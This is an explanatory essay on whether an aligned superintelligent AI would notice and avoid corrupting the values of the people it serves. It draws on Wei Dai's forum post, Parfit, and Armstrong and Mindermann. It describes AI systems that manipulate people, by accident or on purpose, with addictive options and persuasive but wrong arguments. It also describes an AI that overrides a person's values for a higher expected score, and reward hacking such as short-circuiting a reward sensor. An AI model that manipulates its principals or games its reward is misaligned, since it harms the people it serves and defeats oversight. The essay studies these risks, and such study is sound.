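# Would a superintelligent AI notice and avoid corrupting human values?

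## The question, and the argument that a smarter AI would avoid the problem

Value corruption is a change in someone's values, or a distortion of their value judgements, that makes them worse by some standard other than the changed values themselves. People corrupt one another's values through flattery, propaganda and bad company. In AI safety, the term also covers the less familiar case of an AI that accidentally corrupts the values of someone it is trying to help.

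Suppose a retired teacher asks an AI assistant to help her decide how to spend her time and savings. The AI aims only to serve her. Over two years it finds her pastimes that she enjoys more than anything she did before, answers each moral doubt she raises with the best argument it can find, and makes tedious decisions for her. By the end she has dropped her friends and stopped giving to charity, and her view of what she owes other people would once have appalled her. She is content, and says when asked that the AI has served her well. But the AI's help produced the values by which she now judges it, so her approval is poor evidence that it has.

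People's values drift over a lifetime, and some of that drift is part of growing up rather than damage. The worry is about changes that the person should not welcome. A natural reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would foresee these changes better than any human could, and would avoid them.

### What "aligned" and "superintelligent" mean

An aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or group whose wishes or values the AI is there to serve, such as the teacher in the example, a company, or a government. This definition covers only the AI's motive. An AI that orders lilies for a woman with hay fever because it believes she would like them is aligned but mistaken. An aligned AI can also be mistaken about morals and psychology, so it can harm its principal while trying to do what the principal wants.

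Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that an AI's effects are good as well as its aims. An AI that corrupted its principal's values would not be aligned in this sense. This broader definition does not make the problem smaller, because someone would still have to work out how to build an AI that avoids corrupting those values.

The word "wants" is also ambiguous. It could mean what the teacher asks for today or what she would ask for after a year of careful thought. Developers have to choose between these meanings when they design an alignment scheme, a plan for what an AI should aim at and how to make it do so. Two AIs aligned under different schemes can treat the same request differently.

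A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has more than one dimension. *Book Review* (2020), a review of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, quotes the book's answer that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension. That answer gives the phrase a meaning but doesn't settle which dimensions are relevant to a given job. Because the definition of superintelligence covers only "nearly all" tasks, an AI could meet it by outdoing everyone at work such as mathematics,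 engineering and the prediction of behaviour, and still be no better than a thoughtful person at telling moral growth from moral damage.

### Four ways to do harm by helping

Wei Dai described the problem in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", a short post published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 16 December 2018. Dai is a computer engineer who has written for many years about AI safety and the nature of philosophical reasoning. He started from two known weaknesses of machine learning systems, which learn to make judgements from examples.

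- Distributional shift is a move to situations unlike those in which a system's judgement was formed. A program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may miss them at night.
- An adversarial example is an input found by search on which a system's judgement fails although it works well on ordinary inputs. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, and an image classifier takes a panda for a gibbon.

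Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. Evolution and upbringing formed them in a limited range of circumstances, with little foresight. In the comments, he wrote that the comparison had changed his view of bad human judgement. He had thought of it as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly outside it.

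He named four ways in which an aligned AI could take people out of that region.

An AI could give people power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development cannot keep up. A man who behaves decently among neighbours who can answer back might behave differently as the ruler of a simulated world. Dai was still raising this concern in November 2025, when he mentioned power over space colonies and vast virtual environments in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list of the risks he has tried to explain to others. Even when nobody abuses their power, new situations can make it hard to judge what is right. In a discussion from the same month as the 2018 post, Dai imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures who seem to be sentient. Everyday moral instincts did not develop to handle questions such as whether the player may switch the game off, and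 whether it matters if she saves it first or if identical creatures are living in another copy. Keeping the game running forever is not a safe default either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

New options can also be irresistible to one part of a person's motivation without suiting the rest. Dai's examples are stronger versions of addiction to video games and social media. The AI could cause such an addiction without intending to. For example, a user might ask for entertainment he will enjoy, and the AI might design it so well that he never again considers whether this is the life he wanted.

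More subtly, an AI could go wrong while trying to find out what people like. Suppose it describes possible futures to someone and keeps the one she rates highest. Each rating reflects the future's real worth to her plus some error in her judgement. With five futures the error may do little harm, but with a billion, the top-rated one probably owes its place largely to an unusually large error in its favour. If worth and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the top-rated future's lead over a typical one is error, and the size of that error grows with the number of options. If big errors are more common than big merits, almost the whole lead can be error. The AI has then searched for adversarial examples against her values while sincerely trying to learn them. Dai suspects that something like this already happens without AI, and that many ineffective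 charities may succeed because they appeal to the part of the mind that estimates how much good a gift does.

The last of the four is argument. An AI could, at a person's request or to be useful, produce moral or philosophical reasoning that is extremely persuasive but wrong, without lying. For example, a user might ask what he owes to future generations, and reorganize his life around the AI's mistaken answer because neither of them can find the flaw in it.

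Dai granted that new technologies and new addictions would arrive without AI. But he claimed that AI would by default make things much worse, by speeding up such technologies more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle them. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019) lists this imbalance separately from the risk of AIs with the wrong goals.

All this rests on an analogy, and one researcher replied under the post that the analogy is weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and can often tell when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments far from the one in which humans evolved, whereas the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers lie very close to their training data. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he wrote that both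 can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion he already wants, and that one can be confident enough to override the other. He cited cults and conspiracy theories as evidence that humans sometimes get past this check, and he expected it to hold up less well against a more powerful search. Neither offered measurements. The analogy is a good reason to take the four routes seriously, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an AI would follow them.

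### Deliberate manipulation

The other "neglected problem" in Dai's title is deliberate manipulation by AIs that serve someone else or nobody. He thought the attacker had an advantage because it can easily check whether the target has adopted the new values or begun to act in the attacker's interest. A defending AI has no such test of success, because nobody has a clear way to distinguish manipulation from useful information. A person could cut off all outside contact, but this would greatly hinder their own moral development.

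More intelligence offers little reassurance against a deliberate attacker, who may be just as intelligent and has no wish to avoid the damage. The hope that a smarter AI would take care applies to accidental corruption, where the AI's motives are good. Both problems require the AI to distinguish persuasion from information, whether it is shielding its principal from manipulative messages or talking with her itself.

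### CyberByte's question and Dai's answer

In a comment to Dai, a forum user named CyberByte suggested that a superintelligent AI would avoid corrupting human values. CyberByte first asked what it could mean for someone's values to be mistaken if those values are the standard to which an AI should align, a question the next section takes up. CyberByte then granted, for argument's sake, that values can be corrupted. Dai evidently thinks it wrong to corrupt people's values, at least in certain circumstances, so an AI aligned with Dai would agree and would not corrupt anyone on purpose. Dai had also thought of the risk of accidental corruption, and CyberByte suggested that a superintelligence, presumably much smarter than Dai, would think of it too and try hard to avoid it. CyberByte said this reasoning sounded a bit naive but was not sure it was wrong.

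Dai did not dispute that a superintelligence could think of the problem. His answer went elsewhere.

Dai said that his objection to intentionally corrupting people's values has limits. He would not want to corrupt people who roughly share his moral and philosophical outlook. But he might be willing to try to manipulate someone whose values are very likely wrong, such as a person who wants only to maximise the complexity of the universe, especially if that person were trying to manipulate him. An AI that faithfully adopted Dai's values would also adopt this exception.

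His first point about accidental corruption was that other people may overlook the problem or worry about it less than he does. Under some alignment schemes, he argued, an AI would be only as worried as the person it serves, and so would make little effort to prevent it. This is easiest to see with a corrigible AI, one that helps its principal stay in control and correct the AI's mistakes. If the principal isn't concerned about the risk to her own values, an AI that defers to her may do nothing about it, however well it understands what is happening. Alignment schemes differ a good deal in this respect, and a later section compares them.

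Then he turned to his own case, in which the principal does care. If AIs speed up technological progress more than moral and philosophical progress, his AI may face choices that it cannot settle alone, and it may not know how to ask him about them without the risk that asking corrupts him. A conservative AI might be unable to decide anything, or might repeatedly settle for inferior options that seem safe, while a less conservative one might corrupt him despite trying hard not to.

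Dai later expanded on his remark about other people's lack of concern. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argued that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI while a safety problem they understand remains open, but quite likely to release one if they don't understand the problem. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists distributional shift in humans and unintentional manipulation among the problems that may need more explaining. Dai also sees a possible source of hope in future AI advisers, who might understand problems that present decision-makers do not. CyberByte had a similar thought seven years earlier, but Dai adds that this hope depends on AI becoming competent at philosophy, because many of these problems are philosophical.

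### The argument in four premises

CyberByte asked a question and did not set out a proof. Written as an argument, the reasoning has four premises:

1. There is a fact about which changes to a person's values count as corruption.
2. A superintelligence could recognise corruption.
3. An aligned superintelligence would care about avoiding it.
4. A superintelligence that recognises corruption and cares about avoiding it would succeed.

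If all four are true, an aligned superintelligence will not corrupt human values. Only premise 2 is squarely about intelligence.

Premise 1 is that some changes to human values really are corruption. The argument fails without it, because no amount of intelligence can discover a fact that does not exist. But rejecting the premise also removes much of the worry, since if no change is really corruption, there is nothing for the AI to avoid. Both supporters and critics of the argument therefore usually have to defend some version of the premise.

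Premise 2 is the strongest part of the appeal to a smarter AI, but it conflates two abilities. The first is knowing that the problem exists, which any AI that has read Dai's post does. The second is telling whether a given argument would enlighten or mislead a particular person in a particular conversation. CyberByte's inference from "Dai thought of it" supports the first ability but gives little evidence of the second. A doctor can similarly know that drugs interact without knowing that two particular drugs will interact in a particular patient. The second ability requires evidence about the person, and probably skill in moral philosophy. Whether that skill will keep pace with AI's other abilities is an open question. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and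 science.

Premise 3 concerns motive. A confidence trickster may understand his victim's values perfectly and still cheat him. Dai's point about less worried principals applies to this premise, and it would hold even if every AI were very good at spotting corruption.

Premise 4 depends partly on intelligence. A more capable AI will find safe courses of action that a weaker one would miss, but it can only choose among those that exist. Dai's dilemma between paralysis and recklessness is one objection to this premise. Another is that an AI that stops to be careful might lose out to competitors.

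Doubting one of the premises does not show that corruption will happen, only that intelligence and alignment do not rule it out. But small doubts add up. Suppose there is a fact about corruption, and each of the three later premises has an illustrative 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

CyberByte's question also leaves out weaker AIs. The argument is about a superintelligence, but none of Dai's four routes requires one. Weaker systems can design addictive entertainment or produce a persuasive bad argument, and they come before a superintelligence does. By the time an AI is wise enough to protect its principal's values, earlier AIs may already have changed those values.

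## What it means for human values to be corrupted

If earlier AIs change people's values before a wiser one arrives, it matters whether the new values are worse or only different. Premise 1 of the argument is that some changes really make values worse, though CyberByte doubted whether that idea made sense.

### Can a value system be wrong?

An image classifier that labels a panda a gibbon is wrong because the animal really is a panda. CyberByte could find no comparable fact that would make a person's values wrong. An AI aligned with someone's values treats them as the standard for checking its own judgements, so if that person prefers one future to another, there seems to be nothing further for them to get wrong. An objective morality could supply the missing standard, but CyberByte thought developers should then probably align the AI with that morality rather than with anybody's values.

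Dai admitted that he had no formal account. His intuition was that outside the small region where people judge sensibly, their value judgments are more or less random. He did not think an AI should treat those judgments as a person's real values and pursue whatever scores highest.

CyberByte found this somewhat compelling but doubted that arbitrary verdicts are wrong, since all basic values are arbitrary in a sense. If someone values honesty only because it makes people happy, then happiness is her basic value, and she may have no further reason for valuing it. CyberByte also doubted that people would give random verdicts at all, and expected to be indifferent between two wholly alien situations. Anyone who then persuaded CyberByte to prefer one would probably have changed CyberByte's beliefs rather than values. Even in familiar cases, such as whether society should invest in education or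 healthcare, CyberByte couldn't choose, mainly for lack of knowledge about what each would achieve.

Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values that people learned as children about familiar situations, and values with a deep philosophical justification, seemed to him less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Verdicts reached by stretching a value far beyond the cases that formed it seemed to him more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

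The point about indifference led him to revise his account. He now suggested that people apply their values to a mental model of the physical world rather than to the world itself, and that in a sufficiently alien situation the model breaks down before they can apply their values. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores a similar limit in a fictional memoir about humans who are aligned with ants. The humans work on things that ants have concepts for, such as bridges and defence, and this keeps them from investigating the world scientifically.

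Dai's revision is a partial concession, since a fault in someone's picture of the world is a fault in her beliefs, not her values. But she is still vulnerable, because a mental model that fails can give her a wrong picture instead of none. The player whose computer game has evolved sentient creatures may see only characters on a screen and switch them off without hesitating. Her values about killing haven't changed, but she doesn't apply them because she doesn't realize the creatures are sentient. An AI that searches for futures she will rate highly can exploit errors in her picture of those futures as easily as errors in her values.

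CyberByte finally asked what would make even a random ranking wrong. Dai proposed that philosophical reasoning could help people find the right way to extend their values from the cases where they make most sense, or discover that there is an objective morality and what it implies for alien cases. A more modest answer is that people's values include views about their other values. A smoker can wish that he didn't want cigarettes, and a father can be ashamed of preferring one child to another. They can criticize their own desires by their own standards. CyberByte partly conceded this, suggesting that conflict among a person's values might be the real problem.

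### The immunity dilemma

Another commenter thought the worry defeats itself. If we can never identify the situations in which our values misfire, the problem is hopeless, because solving it would mean identifying them. If we can identify them, as people do when they realise they are hooked on social media, then only a part of our values misfires and our complete values never do, so an AI that models us accurately will be immune as well.

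An AI could avoid corrupting a person's values without being able to recognize every case of corruption, just as a walker who can't tell thick ice from thin can stay off the lake. It could keep the person it serves close to the kinds of situation in which her values developed, though she would miss some opportunities.

The other half depends on what "can identify" means. A gambler may see what gambling has done to him only after he has lost the house, though his wife saw it years earlier. Other errors may take longer reflection to identify than anyone has yet managed. Dai thought it plausible that explicit reasoning would eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he expected it to go wrong often before then, and thought that perhaps only a small fraction of people would get there. An AI that models the gambler accurately will predict that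 he will bet tonight and regret it next year, but it can't determine from those predictions alone whether to act on his wish to bet or on his later regret.

### Four people whose values changed

To choose between such judgements, an AI would need a standard for telling corruption from growth. Four cases bring out how the candidates differ.

Suppose a wireheader accepted an electrode in the pleasure centre of his brain as a treatment for depression, and now wants nothing but the current. A convert used to think religion foolish, but after a year among believers she is devout and considers her old life shallow. A bigot grew up despising immigrants, but stopped after losing a long series of arguments with a colleague.

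The fourth case is a would-be poet. Parfit (1984) writes in *Reasons and Persons* that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet. He wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting it, whereas someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want to do so only if he still feels like it by then. Parfit later lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that it does.

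*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a character, Derek, who longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue this ambition, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

Whether these changes count as corruption might depend on what the person would have said beforehand, or on what he says afterwards. It might depend on his idealised values, which are what he would value if he knew more and had reflected well. One could also look at how the change came about, or at whether he could still survive without modern technology. The verdicts differ:

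| Standard | Wireheader | Convert | Bigot | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self's approval | Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted, by a career he wanted |
| Later self's approval | Not corrupted | Not corrupted | Not corrupted | Not corrupted, but sorry he became a poet |
| Idealised values | Corrupted | Depends partly on whether the religion is true | Improved | Unclear |
| Quality of the process | Corrupted | Depends on how the believers won her over | Not corrupted, if the arguments were fair | Depends on what the AI told him |
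| Survival test | Corrupted | Not corrupted | Not corrupted | Not corrupted |

### The earlier self and the later self

Asking the earlier self is attractive because the AI has not yet had a chance to influence him. This works for the wireheader, who would have refused the implant had he known. But the former bigot's younger self would have been disgusted by the man he became, even though most people would call that change an improvement. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI which serves only someone's original preferences can lock them in. In their example, a therapy chatbot may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed at first, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

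Parfit's discussion shows how hard it is to decide whether a person's earlier or later values should take priority. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity instead. Parfit argues that it would be irrational for the young man to give those future values the same weight as his present ones, because he now thinks them worthless and has to act on what he now believes. But the middle-aged man he becomes will have equally good grounds for ignoring the values of his youth.

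Parfit allows that people sometimes regard their own change of mind as a corruption. Someone who expects to become less wise should give more weight to what he used to believe. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. Someone who expects to grow wiser should give more weight to what he will come to believe, and Parfit thinks neither expectation is more justified in general. The earlier self's approval is therefore a poor test of corruption, because we can't tell how much weight to give it without already knowing whether the person has become wiser or less wise.

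Some changes are also hard to judge in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls them transformative experiences, and her examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Until the change happens, the person can't know what her new life will be like or what she will want from it. The choice may look irrational to her beforehand but sensible once she has made it.

Approval can also fail gradually. In a thought experiment discussed on LessWrong, Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a mass murderer. He might accept because of the good he could do with the money, but he would then object less to taking a second pill, and even less to a third. He could agree to every pill and still become someone who would have horrified him at the start.

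The later self at least knows what the new life is like, but its approval may be a product of the corruption, as the retired teacher's was. Philosophers discussed a milder form of this problem, called adaptive preferences, long before modern AI. Jon Elster's model was the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, and asks what an AI should do for someone whose preferences have adapted to oppression or addiction. For example, a woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to, and an AI that simply takes her at her word will help keep her from studying.

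Regret doesn't settle whether someone's values were corrupted either. Derek comes to dislike being a poet, but many medical students dislike their third year, and that doesn't show they were wrong to want to be doctors.

### Idealised values

A better-informed self seems a fairer judge than the person before or after the change. The bigot's old values rested partly on false beliefs about immigrants, so knowing more would have changed them anyway. The wireheader would probably be appalled if he could think about his life for a month with the current off. In both cases, judging by idealised values leads to the conclusion most people would expect.

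They help less when a change doesn't come from learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast changes due to learning or reasoning with what they call genuine value change, which can come from drift, choice or transformation. After a genuine value change, the new preferences are no better informed than the old. The convert's case may involve both kinds of change. If her religion makes false factual claims, full information might undo part of her conversion. But she may also have come to value obedience more and independence less, and it isn't obvious that any fact would settle how much of each she should want. Even after years of reflection, two equally careful versions of her might disagree about that.

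The starting point for reflection may also be faulty. In a later post, Dai gave examples of bad meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should be formed or changed. Some people take no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, others award social status for moral certainty, and many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them. Someone like this could reflect for a long time and only become more certain. Dai asked whether human values have a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which people would correct their mistakes and reach the same end point. Idealised values offer a definite standard for most people if the basin is broad, but otherwise they may depend on where a person began. One commenter guessed that the basin is broad in some respects and very narrow in others, but nobody in the discussion claimed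 to have measured it.

Carroll and colleagues point out that even if an AI has identified the right ideal for a person, acting on it could move the person away from it. Suppose Derek's idealised self would want to be a poet, but when the AI encourages Derek to become one, he stops wanting to.

### How the change came about

*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of posts on LessWrong, judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it happens. It argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For example, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz only because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. The sequence treats Daniel's change as legitimate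 and Elsa's as illegitimate because they differ in self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have stopped or redirected it at any point, whereas the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

With this approach, nobody has to decide whose values are better. One can object to what the cult did without objecting to jazz. The approach also applies to the convert, whose experience may have been like Daniel's or like Elsa's.

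But a bad process doesn't always lead to a bad result. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The discovery shows that your belief is unjustified, but not that it is false. Similarly, if someone had secretly given the bigot a pill that cured his prejudice, the method would be objectionable, but his new values could still be better than his old ones. In a reply to a reader, the sequence's author accepted that requiring legitimacy would rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless it worked by a process that was legitimate for all of them.

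Self-determination is hard to judge when nobody is being coerced. The sequence's third jazz lover, Finley, came to love jazz because a recommendation algorithm kept suggesting jazz videos. The sequence treats this change as only partly legitimate. The retired teacher whose AI gradually changed her outlook is a harder case. She asked for help and could have stopped at any time, but the AI answered every moral doubt with the best argument it could find, which may have left her with no reason to want to stop.

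### The survival test

One reader of Dai's post on the basin of attraction wanted a test for corruption that doesn't rely on the changed person's opinions. The reader imagined an AI and a human society shaping each other over many generations, in steps that each generation finds acceptable. We might still consider the result terrible. If those future people disagreed with us, we would need a way to tell whether they were wiser than us or damaged.

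The proposed answer is based on natural selection, which shaped humans to survive as hunter-gatherers. If a change to people's minds leaves them much worse at surviving that way, it has damaged them, and an AI should put much less trust in their values. The reader thought a wireheader with a tent, three months of supplies and a course in wilderness survival would probably not last more than a couple of days.

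This test handles wireheading well but doesn't help with most moral change. The bigot could hunt and gather equally well before and after he lost his prejudice, and the same is true of a tolerant man who is talked into bigotry. The test can even count against a change for the better, since someone who becomes unwilling to kill animals would be worse at feeding himself in the wild. Its author recommended it only as an occasional tie-breaker, and thought that turning humans into maximisers of reproductive success would be nearly as terrifying as an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

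### Changes that nobody chose

If every change that people haven't endorsed is corruption, a great deal of corruption has already happened. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked Dai whether value drift caused by AI was any worse than drift caused by other technology. Dai expected superintelligent AIs to mediate most or all interaction between people, so he thought their effect would be much greater than that of any earlier change in communications.

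Christiano agreed that the effect would be larger than those of the past, but doubted that more of it would be unwelcome. An aligned AI would at least try to minimise the harm, though perhaps imperfectly. He suggested that social changes over the last few centuries, such as compulsory schooling, new kinds of jobs, weaker family ties and declining religion, may have had a larger unendorsed effect on values than AI will. He saw no principled reason to expect the historical changes to be good and those from AI to be bad.

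Christiano offered this as a plausible guess, without measurements, but it is a useful warning against treating unplanned change as damage. Most people today don't think that schooling corrupted their ancestors' values, but schooling helped form the values by which they judge this. A devout villager from 1600 might see the decline of religion as a catastrophe.

He also described a loss that can happen even if nobody's values get worse. He expected both kinds of change to be positive on average, leaving aside the opportunities lost. People today could still let their values develop in whatever way they would most endorse on reflection, and they lose that option if they let their values drift in any other way. A society could therefore improve its values and still regret how it did so. The historical comparison makes AI look less exceptional, but it doesn't show that the next change will be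 harmless.

### What realists and anti-realists can mean by "corrupted"

Moral realists believe that basic moral facts are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They can say that someone's values are corrupted when those values move away from the facts. If immigrants really do deserve equal respect, the bigot's values improved, even if nobody in his town agrees. For a realist, CyberByte's objection fails because human values are not the ultimate standard.

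Realists face the difficulty of finding out what the moral facts are. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. In the most ambitious version, our values are deeply mistaken in ways we can't correct. These arguments are extremely controversial, as Dale and Saad say. But if the most ambitious version were right, we could know what "corruption" means and still be unable to recognise it, since any move away from our present values might be an improvement.

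Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes. Many of them still think some moral claims are true, in roughly the way claims about etiquette are. The philosopher Sharon Street, whose work Dale and Saad discuss, holds that the moral facts are those that a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. On such a view, corruption can mean that people's values move away from what the procedure would yield.

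However, an AI can alter the attitudes that go into the procedure. If the procedure used whatever people think at the moment, an AI that turned everyone into a contented wireheader might make wireheading right. An anti-realist can avoid this by specifying which attitudes count, such as those people held before the AI influenced them or those they formed by a process they controlled. But this choice is itself a value judgement, and people may disagree about it. A strict anti-realist might conclude that the convert is corrupt by her brother's standards but not by her priest's, and that there is no further fact about whether she is corrupt.

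Premise 1 is therefore fairly secure for wireheading and Elsa's cult, which realists and most anti-realists can agree to condemn. It is much less secure for the convert or the retired teacher. If realists are right, a superintelligence with enough philosophical skill might discover whether the convert's or the teacher's values have become worse, but if anti-realists are right, someone may first have to tell it whose standard to use.

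## Whether corruption can be detected from what people say and do

Even an AI with an agreed standard for corruption would have to work out whether a particular change meets it. Premise 2 of the argument is that a superintelligence could do this, and the case for it begins with how well a superintelligence could predict people. The gambler's wife saw his trouble years before he did, though she had no training in psychology and had only him to learn from. A superintelligence could compare him with millions of other gamblers, and might predict the month he will remortgage the house. It could notice that the retired teacher tells her sister and her doctor different things about how happy she is. Regret, addiction and self-contradiction all show in behaviour, and an AI far better than us at nearly everything should be far better at detecting them.

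*What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post about defining the behaviour we would want from an AI, allows schemes that need infinite computing power or any number of questions to a human. So suppose the AI even knows exactly what a person would do and say in every possible situation. It might still not know which changes to her values are corrupt.

### Four readings of one gambler

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assumed perfect prediction of this kind and showed that it is not enough to determine what a person wants. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches someone act and infers her reward function, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation. If people always chose the action that was best by their own standards, an AI could recover the scores by watching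 them in enough situations. Because they don't, it must also infer a planner, the process that turns a person's wants into actions, including its biases and lapses. The AI sees only the behaviour that the wants and the planner produce together, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten and having to work out what each one is.

Take the gambler in two situations. On Friday night he can bet or go home, and he bets. On Saturday morning he can say that he regrets it or that he is glad, and he says that he regrets it. Here are four accounts of him, with the score that each gives to every option:

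| Reading | Bet | Go home | Say he regrets it | Say he is glad | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed script |
| Weak-willed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score, except in the casino |

All four readings predict his behaviour equally well, though most people would choose the weak-willed one. The other three follow Armstrong and Mindermann's construction. An AI that accepted the rational reading would drive him to the casino and treat his complaining afterwards as something he enjoys. If it accepted the anti-rational reading, it should prevent him from doing anything he chooses. If he has no preferences, nothing it does for him matters.

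Watching him for longer doesn't help, because one can extend each reading to any new situation in the same way. Asking him what he really wants doesn't help either, because his answer is just more behaviour, and an anti-rational man would give the answer he least wants to give.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

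### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they draw a curve through a set of points, since infinitely many curves would fit. They usually prefer the simplest one, and an AI could likewise try to prefer the simplest reading of what people say and do. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a reading by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

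The three strange readings are about as simple as any reading that fits the gambler can be. Running a fitting reading's planner on its reward function produces his behaviour, so the reading can't be much shorter than the shortest description of what he does. The strange readings are hardly any longer than that description. The rational one, for example, adds only the instructions "score 1 for whatever he does and 0 for everything else" and "take the highest score".

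Even if the AI arrives at a sensible reading of a person's behaviour, a reading with the opposite values fits equally well. This second reading puts a minus sign in front of every score and has the planner seek low scores instead of high ones. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. The AI therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

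Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible reading is probably much more complex than the strange ones, though they present this as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong this effect is for them and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need a standard for what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people can judge their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

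A superintelligence might refute the conjecture by discovering a short theory of human error. That would remove some of the strange readings, but the sensible reading's mirror image would still be almost as simple. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible reading has the shortest program, but only if they already knew which reading was sensible.

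### Changed values or overridden ones

The same ambiguity affects changes in values. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can override someone's behaviour, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Suppose an AI runs the cult that made Elsa love jazz. On one reading, Elsa is rational throughout, and under the cult's influence she wants jazz. On another, she wants what she always wanted, but the cult has taken control of what she does. Both readings predict the same behaviour, but only one describes corruption.

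Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores badly by that function. This test would count the cult as overriding, provided the AI is already using Elsa's old reward function. It would also count an AI's failure to make her perfectly rational as overriding. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they have not captured ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

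Even a small doubt about which reading is right can lead an AI to override someone's values. Suppose an AI is 99 per cent sure that Elsa's old values are her real ones. Leaving her alone scores 10 points on either reading. Giving her a craving that is very easy to satisfy scores 9.5 points by her old values, but 100 if the craving counts as what she really wants. The expected score for giving her the craving is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, so an AI that maximises expected score will do it. These numbers are illustrative, but Armstrong and Mindermann find it very plausible that such opportunities exist.

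An AI might learn more by examining how a person thinks. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his confident bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two calculations are different even though they lead to the same action, so someone who could read the program running in her brain might be able to tell what she wanted.

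This is an advantage for a superintelligence with a detailed brain scan, because the impossibility result covers only behaviour. But neurons aren't labelled the way a program's variables can be, with names like "chance of winning", so the AI would need some way to decide which processes in Alice's brain count as wanting something and which count as a habit or a mistake. For the gambler, it might find one process that drives him towards the casino and another that produces his regret, and still have to decide which of them reflects what he values.

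### When approval may be corrupt

An AI can also learn by trying things and seeing how people rate them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied an AI whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a game-playing AI scores highly by driving a boat in circles while losing every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. They also mention a human supervisor whom someone has deceived or inappropriately influenced. The retired teacher's approval could be a corrupt reward of this kind if the AI has inappropriately influenced the teacher.

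Their central theorem concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an AI collects than it could have if it had known the true reward function. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and rewards evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If every true reward function and every way of corrupting it are possible, then any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

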